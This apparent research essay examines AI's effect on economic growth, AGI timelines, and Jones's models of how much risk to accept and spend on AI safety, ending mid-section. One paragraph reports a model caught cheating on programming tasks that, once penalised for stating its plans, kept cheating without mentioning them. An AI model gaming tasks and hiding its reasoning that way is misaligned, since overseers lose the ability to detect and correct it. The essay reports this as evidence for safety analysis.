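Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so making it infinitely productive would add only about 2% to GDP if σ is one half. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI becoming infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP. At their preferred σ of 0.3, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. With σ at one half it would rise by 50%, and with σ at three quarters it would more than triple. The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure directly for an economy full of capable AI.

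The formula also helps quantify Karnofsky's doubt about AI that can automate only 99% of research. If AI became infinitely good at 99% of the whole economy's work, measured by cost, output would rise about sevenfold at σ = 0.3, but growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the last 1%.

### How fast growth could accelerate

Jones and Tonetti then let AI automate the production of ideas as well as goods. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. They run the model twice, each time matching it to a different part of American history.

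In the first run, machines improve relative to workers as fast as they have across private business since 1950. Growth creeps up from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their old trend. In the second, every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite just before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped describing anything real, but it does show that weak links delay an explosion without always preventing one.)

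Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates support the idea that the breadth of automation matters. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. But they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6% a year to 0.1%.

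The other obvious objection is that AI could take over tasks much faster than computers did. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of Jones's analysis whose fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones allows for. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks.

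Jones is less sceptical than the first run might suggest, and expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. But in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) pointed out that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. AI might be just the next big idea that keeps growth at 2%. New technologies also take decades to spread, partly because firms have to redesign factories and reorganise work around them.

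AI's dangers could arrive quickly even if its benefits come slowly. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may even bring the risks forward, since damaging a single link can cause great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could still help someone hack the financial system. The weak-link case for growth policy is therefore no reason to worry less about safety.

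### Permission and testing

A bottleneck makes growth policy more valuable only if policy can ease it. Governments can shorten the time that drug trials spend recruiting patients, negotiating with hospitals and waiting for regulators, but they can't shorten the five years it takes to measure five-year survival.

Eli Dourado, an economist who works on technology policy, made the best-known version of this argument in his essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023). He asked whether AI might be like the internet, which changed daily life without doing much for measured productivity. Health care, housing, energy and transport are large parts of the economy, and Dourado thinks regulation and public opposition hold them back more than any shortage of intelligence does. An AI could design an apartment block in seconds or propose a thousand new drugs, but the builder would still need permission to build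 and each drug would still need a trial.

AI may not loosen these constraints by itself. It can draft an environmental review in an afternoon, but opponents can also use it to draft objections. It may create so much wealth that voters stop tolerating delay, but the gains from building in San Francisco have been huge for decades and the city still hasn't allowed much of it, so larger gains may not be enough. Dourado's argument does depend on governments keeping control. If AI systems took power from people, or one country used them to dominate the rest, zoning boards would do little to limit growth.

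Testing could become a bottleneck in research. If AI generates hypotheses quickly, laboratories may soon have more than they can test. In his San Francisco talk, Jones mentioned the need to run experiments as a real-world constraint, though he thinks AI can help scientists design them, evaluate the results and choose what to try next.

A longer list of ideas helps because scientists can test the best ones first. But if many ideas go untested for lack of laboratory time, money for instruments and technicians should do more good than it used to, while money for extra theorists does less.

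### Which policies keep their value

The table applies this reasoning to the movement's main policies. It assumes that AI automates desk work well before physical work, and that governments still decide what people may build and sell.

| Policy | Likely effect of powerful AI |
|---|---|
| Grants that mainly pay people to calculate, write code or develop theory | Replaces most of the benefit |
| Visas for researchers who do that kind of work | Replaces most of the benefit |
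| More homes in expensive cities | Leaves most of the benefit alone |
| Money for laboratories, instruments and skilled technicians | Makes it more valuable, at least until robots can do the work |
| Faster clinical trials and drug approvals | Makes it more valuable |
| Faster permits for power lines, power stations and factories | Makes it more valuable, but some of these projects may also speed up AI |

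Research funding therefore doesn't have a single k. A science agency that expected powerful AI soon might keep its budget but shift much of it from salaries for people who generate ideas to testing. The benefits might also come sooner than the usual 20 years if AI shortened the steps between a laboratory result and a product.

Immigration priorities would change in a similar way. Davidson's case for skilled visas rests on a shortage of researchers, which AI could end. But Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still do some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after an elderly patient with dementia. If they are right, there is a case for more visas for electricians and carers, but the movement has mostly campaigned for engineers and scientists.

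Housing is harder to classify than it appears in the table. Lower rents would be welcome in any economy, but part of the growth case for building in San Francisco is that workers are more productive there. If AI took over the jobs that draw people to the city, that part of the benefit would shrink.

### How soon might AI automate research?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have shifted sharply. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls preparing a video about why experts had become more bearish, but opinion reversed before he published it. A jump in the ability of AI agents at the end of 2025 caused the reversal.

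The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, now has some of the shortest prominent AI timelines. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the director's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

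Most of the update rests on evidence from a single company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. Its main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI alone produced a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

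Lifland and colleagues then extend the trend in several ways. A simple projection of AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good experiments, gives a superhuman researcher between July and September 2027. Other simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, once adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, and a mistake in those would affect many of the dates at once.

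Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and what METR saw often had several plausible interpretations. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but measured progress only doubled. Staff may be exaggerating, but the figures would also fit if staff time made up about half of what limits progress and the rest was things like computing power and waiting for experiments to finish. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks big enough to prevent further progress.

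OpenAI reports much less acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the company's study came out two weeks after METR's, had richer data and found only a small increase in the pace of progress. A Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts that pace at 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of a standard capability index, compared with 14 points a year in an outside estimate for the leading models. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They were good at monitoring training runs (79%) but poor at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). Researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind the latest models.

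OpenAI is nonetheless aiming for full automation of the job. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an AI "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Doubters have reasons besides OpenAI's figures. Mother Jones notes that recent gains came alongside huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue, and that tests measure capabilities better than real-world effects. Wiblin made a related point in July about METR's best-known graph, which tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. The tasks are unusually tidy. Among tasks of the length that AI completes half the time, METR's rule of thumb is that it always succeeds at a third, sometimes at a third and never at the rest, so a company can't get every job done just by letting the AI try again.

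Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Our research* lists abstracts of papers by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In one, Davidson argues that shortages of training data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. In another, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the most explosive kind of growth is harder to reach than economists' models imply, because the time AI takes to produce its own successor would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

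Many people who doubt the 2027 forecast still expect powerful AI quite soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member whom he considers not at all prone to hype, expects a basic form of superintelligence in "maybe 5-10 years". He heard this at a conference of AI insiders, who may well have entered the field because they expect a lot from AI.

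Economists' forecasts are far lower. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. Both estimates predate the current generation of AI agents, so they deserve less weight now than when they came out.

For AI that automates research, 2% a year looks too low, and 10% could easily be too low as well. A lower figure is easier to defend for AI that has changed the whole economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, because weak links could hold back the economy for years after AI automates research. Which date matters depends on the policy. A grant for theoretical work loses its value once AI can do that work, but a power line is useful for as long as people need the electricity.

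### Which future to plan for

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, argues that people who take the 2027 forecasts seriously shouldn't automatically drop work that pays off later, even within AI safety. The note separates the probability of a timeline from a person's leverage in it, meaning how much good their work would do if that timeline turned out to be the real one. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

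People usually argue for concentrating on the 2027 timeline because fewer people are preparing for it and the risk of AI taking over is higher. But a later date gives safety researchers time to train more people, raise more money and work out what to do. Forethought also estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be worth 30 to 50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a small group to seize power. It estimates that the 2035 future is also worth 55 to 90% more than the 2045 one, largely because authoritarian governments would have more influence by 2045.

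Reducing the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point if powerful AI arrives in 2035 would therefore be worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if it arrives in 2027. Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately may still do more good by preparing for 2027. Funders have more leverage if AI arrives in 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully in a year or two. Work on improving the future if people keep control probably has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away.

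These numbers are judgements, and they deliberately leave out how likely each date is. If somebody now thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, a 30 to 50% advantage for the later date doesn't outweigh that difference. The note also appeared ten months before METR's report, which persuaded many people to move their forecasts forward.

The distinction is still useful for growth policy. A campaigner for university science has plenty of leverage if AI automates research in 2045, but almost none if it does so in 2027. To justify her work, she need only believe that late automation is likely enough, and her work valuable enough in that case, to make up for the chance that automation comes early and her work achieves nothing. Clinical trial reform, by contrast, is more urgent the sooner AI starts producing more drug candidates than the present system can test. The reform will be worth most then,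 and legislators may take years to pass it.

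## How much is it worth paying to reduce the risk from AI?

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who built the weak-link models with Tonetti, has tried to work out how far ordinary economics can support the case for AI safety without longtermism, which people often assume it depends on because almost any precaution looks cheap next to trillions of future lives. He values lives much as a government does when it decides whether a safer road junction is worth the money. He uses one model to work out how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth, and another to work out how much society should spend to reduce the risk.

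### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, imagines an AI that society can switch on and off. While it runs, the economy grows by g = 10% a year, but there is also a chance δ = 1% each year that it kills everyone. Society chooses the number of years, T, to leave it on. Afterwards consumption stays at whatever level it has reached. Expected welfare is then proportional to:

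e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the probability of surviving. In the second, c₀ is consumption per person today, and u is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets each year from consuming that much. One more year of AI raises consumption by g but carries a chance δ of losing everything, so it is worth having as long as:

δ × v(c) < g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an American today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. With g ÷ δ = 10, society should keep the AI running until growth has raised v from 6 to 10.

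People value their lives more as they get richer, but how much more depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Economists measure this with γ, the curvature of utility. At γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and at γ = 3, a quarter as much.

| Curvature (γ) | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Extinction risk accepted |
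|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, then, society should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ is only 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature of the utility function. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

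The steep drop between γ = 1 and γ = 2 happens because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, the ceiling is 7 in units where an American's wellbeing today is 6. Even infinite wealth would raise that wellbeing by only a sixth, which is a poor reason to risk the six units the person already has.

### Longer lives change the answer

In a second version of the model, society chooses once whether to adopt the AI, accepting a one-time risk of extinction and then growing at 10% a year permanently, or to refuse it and keep growing at 2%. Jones also considers an AI that brings infinite consumption immediately (a "singularity"), or one that cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

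| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In slides from August 2025, Jones summarises the results for the case where people don't live longer as "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, but that is roughly right only when γ is 3.

Longer lives matter so much because their value isn't subject to the limit on the benefits of consumption. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year in addition to the death rate. At today's death rate of 1%, the future is worth 50 years of present wellbeing (1 ÷ 0.02). Halving the death rate raises that to 67 years (1 ÷ 0.015). A 25% chance of extinction would bring it back down to 50, so even a person who cares nothing for extra consumption should accept a risk of up to 25% in exchange for halving the death rate. In this model,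 being killed by an AI is about as bad for a person as dying of cancer.

In Jones's model, people who care more about the future are more cautious about AI if it brings only wealth, but less cautious if it also lowers mortality. When he discounts the future less, the largest acceptable risk for a singularity at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. Part of the reason is that Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and he counts all the extra people. In another of his examples, the number of births each year stays fixed and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans would then be worth a risk of up to 50%, which is still a high risk for longtermists to accept.

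### Which curvature is right?

The choice of γ also matters for growth policy. Davidson's and Clancy's estimates of the value of research assume log utility (γ = 1). Someone who uses their figures to argue for science funding but insists on γ = 3 for AI risk is making inconsistent assumptions about the value of money.

Economists have tried to estimate γ from how much more people pay for safety as they get richer. Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed, in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), cites studies in which the value of a life rises by about 5 to 10% when income rises by 10%. In Jones's framework that implies a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, so people would be even more willing to gamble than under log utility. Jones finds the consequences of such a low γ unappealing, because with γ at 1 or below, society should accept any risk short of certain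 extinction in return for a singularity. That seems a fair objection to the conclusion, but the evidence still supports a low γ. However, the studies compare people whose incomes differ by ordinary amounts, so we can learn little from them about how much people would value becoming 55 times richer.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people instinctively see the first as worse, and if they are right, every risk level he calculates as acceptable is too high. Like much of this literature, the model assumes that a world without the new technology is perfectly safe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) dispute in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Jones warns that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive (Stanford GSB, 2024).

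### Houlden's pauses

The single choice between adopting AI and refusing it leaves out the option of waiting. A society willing to accept a 25% risk might still do better to wait if researchers could make AI safer in the meantime. But an extra 0.5% of people die each year that the medical advances are delayed. Leaving consumption aside, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile for the people in this model if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point.

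Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an extension of Jones's work written for effective altruists, builds pauses into the model. Jones's on-and-off model is biased in favour of AI because growth stops once the AI is off. Houlden first corrects this by adding ordinary growth of 2% a year. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. In most of the other cases he tries, the change is modest.

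He then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI-driven growth at 30%. The pause improved welfare only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. The largest gain was 3.27% in the value of the future. In the other cases, the harm from delay outweighed the benefit of added safety, with net losses of around 0.4%.

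Finally, Houlden let society choose how long to pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. He concluded that even a short pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he posted a correction. His code had picked choices that were better than nearby alternatives but missed better ones further away, and the new code finds worthwhile pauses that the old code missed. He left the original table and discussion in place, so readers who skip the note at the top will think the model's results are less favourable to pauses than they are. Houlden also stresses that a pause makes nothing safer unless people use the time for safety work.

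### How much should society spend?

Jones's second model, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that AI is coming anyway. It uses the $10 million at which American agencies typically value a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $86,000). If the danger lies somewhere in the next twenty years, that might justify spending about 5% of GDP each year, counting only the benefit to people alive now.

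Jones compares this with the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He claims only that people will pay a lot to avoid dying, not that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but spending may not be able to remove all of it. Jones's model therefore has two inputs for how effectively spending reduces the risk.

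| Input | Meaning | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk if society spends nothing | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that unlimited spending would remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Share of that removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| V | Value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

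If society spends a share s of GDP every year until the danger arrives, the remaining risk is:

δ = δ₀ × (1 − φ) + δ₀ × φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)

Society should raise s until the consumption it gives up with the last dollar is worth as much as the lives that dollar can be expected to save. Each dollar removes less risk than the one before, so if the first is not worth spending, none are. Working out the effect of that first dollar gives Jones's condition for spending anything, which is approximately:

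ξ × T × φ × δ₀ × V > 1

Before using the condition, Jones lowers V from 180 to about 120, because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left to lose by the time the danger arrives. With the baseline values, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 3, so society should spend. If either measure of effectiveness were a fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing.

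In the full solution of the baseline model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk were half as large, optimal spending would fall to 8.3%. If spending could never remove more than a fifth of the risk, it would be 5.9%. Including one future generation of the same size as the present one would raise it to 29.5%.

Jones doesn't know the right inputs, so he also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn evenly from the ranges in the table.

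| Assumptions | Average spending | Runs where zero is best | Runs where at least 1% of GDP is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 8.1% of GDP | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Initial risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

These figures come from the March 2025 version. The simulation results are the same in the January draft, but Jones became more careful about interpreting them. A rougher calculation in the paper gives 1.8% of GDP, which he called "likely optimal" in January but said "could be optimal" in March. In slides from July 2025, he reached the same 1.8% by assuming a risk ten times smaller and spending ten times more effective, which shows how little the evidence constrains either number. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones still recommends spending at least 1%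 of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### Why the largest figures look too high

Some of these percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP, or about $136,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000. That is about a quarter of the cost, so no sensible person would choose to spend that much.

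The problem seems to be the T in the condition for spending anything. Spending at a given rate for ten years removes about ten times as much risk as spending at that rate for one year, but it also costs ten times as much. Jones multiplies the benefit by ten but compares it with the cost of a single year. Without the T, the left side of the condition falls from 3 to 0.3 (or 0.42 without the approximation), and the best policy at the baseline is to spend nothing. Spending would be worthwhile only if the initial risk were above about 2.4%.

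With the same correction, a rough calculation suggests that spending nothing would be best in about five out of six simulation runs when the risk is at most 2%, and in about half of them when it can be as high as 10%. If the risk is 5%, the best level of spending in the corrected baseline is still 8.3% of GDP a year. So Jones's conclusion can still hold, but only if the risk is higher than the 1% he presents as enough, or if the spending is more effective.

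A simpler test doesn't use the model. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $100 billion once is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance that they all die by at least 0.003 percentage points, or one in 34,000. Jones's baseline implies that $100 billion would lower it by only about 0.001 points, but that baseline describes the effect of spending a whole year's GDP. The first $100 billion could well achieve more per dollar, since it would fund the most promising projects.

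In his August 2025 slides, Jones calls $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". That is a much safer conclusion than 8%. The rougher calculation is also valid if 1.8% of GDP is the total for the decade, or about $56 billion a year.

### Where do the risk estimates come from?

With the correction, the amount worth paying depends heavily on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 5%. Jones takes the higher figures from a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the averages were above 10%. But the survey covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction, and one version of the question covered the next century, so a 5% answer to that version doesn't mean a 5% chance that everyone dies in the next ten years.

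Lashkari adds that people are bad at judging small probabilities and that framing affects their answers. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who complains that many of the survey's questions are written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Knowing how to build AI systems also may not make someone good at forecasting what society will do with them.

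People chosen for their forecasting record give much lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting world events, and had them debate one another for months. The median specialist then put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Individual estimates vary more widely than these medians. Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, that some experts' estimates are as low as the risk from asteroids, citing a review by Growiec and Prettner (2025), *The Economics of p(doom)*.

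In the corrected model, a 3% risk falling entirely within the next decade would justify spending about 2.7% of GDP a year. A 0.38% risk would justify no spending, unless spending works much better than Jones assumes. The forecasting tournament gives no strong reason to side with the superforecasters, though. They expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The superforecasters could still be right about the danger, but an estimate for the whole century must depend partly on how soon powerful systems arrive.

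Laboratory evidence can change these estimates. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI read a model's written reasoning and caught it cheating on programming tasks, often after it had openly stated its plan. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. This is a reason to raise δ₀, because the model misbehaved, and to lower ξ, because one of the cheaper ways to supervise a model, reading its reasoning, became less reliable.

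These changes can cancel out. Suppose the risk is 5% and spending a year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable part. The recommended spending under the corrected model is then 8.3% of GDP. If new evidence doubled the risk but reduced the share removed from half to a fifth, the recommended spending would fall slightly, to 7.2%. Worse news about AI models therefore doesn't automatically make the next dollar spent on safety more useful, even though it makes safety more important. It does favour developing new methods over expanding ones that have started to fail.

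### Does spending reduce the risk?

The estimates of effectiveness are based on even less evidence than the estimates of risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, but no experiment supports this. He chose a wide range because he didn't know how effective the spending would be, and his July 2025 slides list the evidence on this as an open question. Even if the chance of extinction did fall by one in 34,000, nobody could observe the change.

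Progress against asteroids is easier to measure. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier guesses that American planetary defence has permanently halved the danger of a devastating impact, for about $3 billion. On her figures, that lowers the chance of losing the American population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points, at a cost of about $750,000 per life saved. Jones values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million, so the programme was well worth the money, and governments could probably have justified spending much more.

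Asteroid defence had public support. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which 60% of American adults said it should be NASA's top priority. But voters struggle to judge whether a government is spending enough on a danger they have never seen, and protection from asteroids benefits every country, including those that pay nothing. Both problems are worse for AI. Other countries can use American alignment research for free, and they may see a chance to get ahead if the United States restricts its own AI companies. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that the US government was keeping its budget for planetary defence while cutting spending on AI risk.

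Competition between companies creates a similar trap, which Jones describes to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory expects its rivals to build the technology whatever it does, and thinks it might build it more safely than they would, so it keeps racing. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on to fund safety research, which would also slow the race a little.

His separation of the two models looks artificial because, as Lashkari points out, most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops. A real safety budget would therefore buy some mixture of research and delay. Lashkari also notes that in mid-2025 the United States was putting about 1% of GDP into AI and between 0.6% and 1.2% into limiting climate change. Spending 8% on AI safety would have been several times what it spent on either, and it isn't clear what the money would have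 bought.

### What this means for priorities

Jones's central conclusion is that society should invest significantly in reducing this risk, and Chevalier calls that conclusion seemingly incontrovertible. It holds despite the problems with Jones's arithmetic, at least for spending on the scale of $100 billion. People can accept it without being longtermists or thinking that catastrophe is likely. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

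A progress advocate could accept all of this and still keep working on science funding, because society underspends on research too. Jones and Summers conservatively estimate that a dollar of R&D returns about $5. To match that, $1 million of safety work would have to lower the chance of all Americans dying by about one in 680 million. If the risk is 1%, that is a reduction of about one seven-millionth.

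This threshold is very low, and a good safety project might exceed it thousands of times over. But a project could also fall short of it, or even increase the risk by making a dangerous system easier to sell, and we have no way to measure which of these is the case. An advocate also doesn't control the $100 billion. In the rough formula for safety work, Jones's models help with L and show why R matters, but they don't estimate F, the share of the risk that the advocate's extra effort would remove.

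## Does speeding up all progress make the long-run future better or worse?

The rough formula includes C, the change that growth work makes to the chance of a catastrophe. If the future could be very long, even a small C might outweigh all of growth's effects on living standards.

### Cowen's case for growth

The progress movement's best-known moral argument comes from Tyler Cowen's 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. Cowen holds that a person's wellbeing matters just as much if she lives in the distant future. Governments usually count future benefits for less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one life today counts as much as 19 lives a century from now, which Cowen thinks is wrong.

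If we don't discount the future, small differences in growth matter a great deal because they compound. Cowen notes that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were. He concludes that societies should aim for the highest sustainable rate of growth, as long as they respect basic human rights.

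The word "sustainable" leaves room for caution, but it is unclear how much. Eli Dourado asked Cowen how much growth a society should give up to reduce existential risk. Cowen replied, in Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019), that good institutions help with both, so improving them covers most practical cases. He admitted that growth and safety will sometimes conflict, and that his book offers no solution when they do. This answer is good enough for zoning, where hardly anyone sees a conflict, but it isn't much help with AI.

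### Moving everything forward a year

The philosopher Toby Ord found a gap in arguments of this kind. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay on Forethought's website, he imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, including science, the economy and social norms, a year ahead of where it would have been. This moves the whole curve of quality of life over time a year to the left. If the curve is rising, people are better off in every year that follows.

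But the curve must end eventually, and the value of moving it depends on whether the end moves too. Suppose quality of life starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year, and the curve would end after ten years.

| | Quality of life in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3 … 10 | 55 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2, 3, 4 … 11 | 65 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2, 3, 4 … 10 | 54 |

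If the end date stays the same, as it would with an asteroid or the death of the sun, humanity swaps a year at 1 for a year at 11. If faster progress brings the end a year sooner, as it might well with a nuclear war or a shortage of some vital resource, humanity loses the year at 1 and gets nothing in return.

Ord doesn't claim that advancing progress is bad. He thinks it is plausible that faster progress would bring humanity's end closer, and also plausible that it wouldn't. Historians who show how much progress has improved life, he argues, haven't addressed this question. He also notes that his argument compares reaching the same advances sooner or later, so it doesn't directly count against Crawford's worry that progress is fragile and could stop.

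There is a simple way to combine the two cases. Moving everything forward always costs one year at today's quality of life. If p is the probability that the end date stays put, the move is worthwhile when:

p × (quality of life in the final year) > (quality of life today)

If the final years are ten times as good as the present, p has to be only 10%, and Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. Natural disasters are very unlikely to end humanity soon. From the fossil record, he puts the danger below one in 1,000 per century. So p is roughly the chance that humanity neither destroys itself nor wears itself out, and most people would put that well above 10%. (Someone who thinks factory farming makes the world bad overall has a stranger reason to move forward, since skipping a bad year is a gain.)

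The gain from speeding up progress is tiny, however, compared with the value of surviving at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. If humanity could eventually settle the galaxies around us, even his lower estimate implied that each second of delay would lose 100 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might change the date of settlement by decades at most. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

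Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014) from the premise that growth can't continue indefinitely. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would become about 10^86 times larger, a factor far greater than the number of atoms in the galaxy. If living standards eventually level off, faster growth helps the people who live before then but does little for those who come later. It matters much more to them whether civilisation reached that level at all, and what sort of civilisation it was.

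On these arguments, even a very small effect of growth on humanity's chance of survival would matter more to a longtermist than higher living standards. If the future lasts a billion years at roughly constant quality, speeding up progress by a year is worth about as much as lowering extinction risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

### Less time in danger

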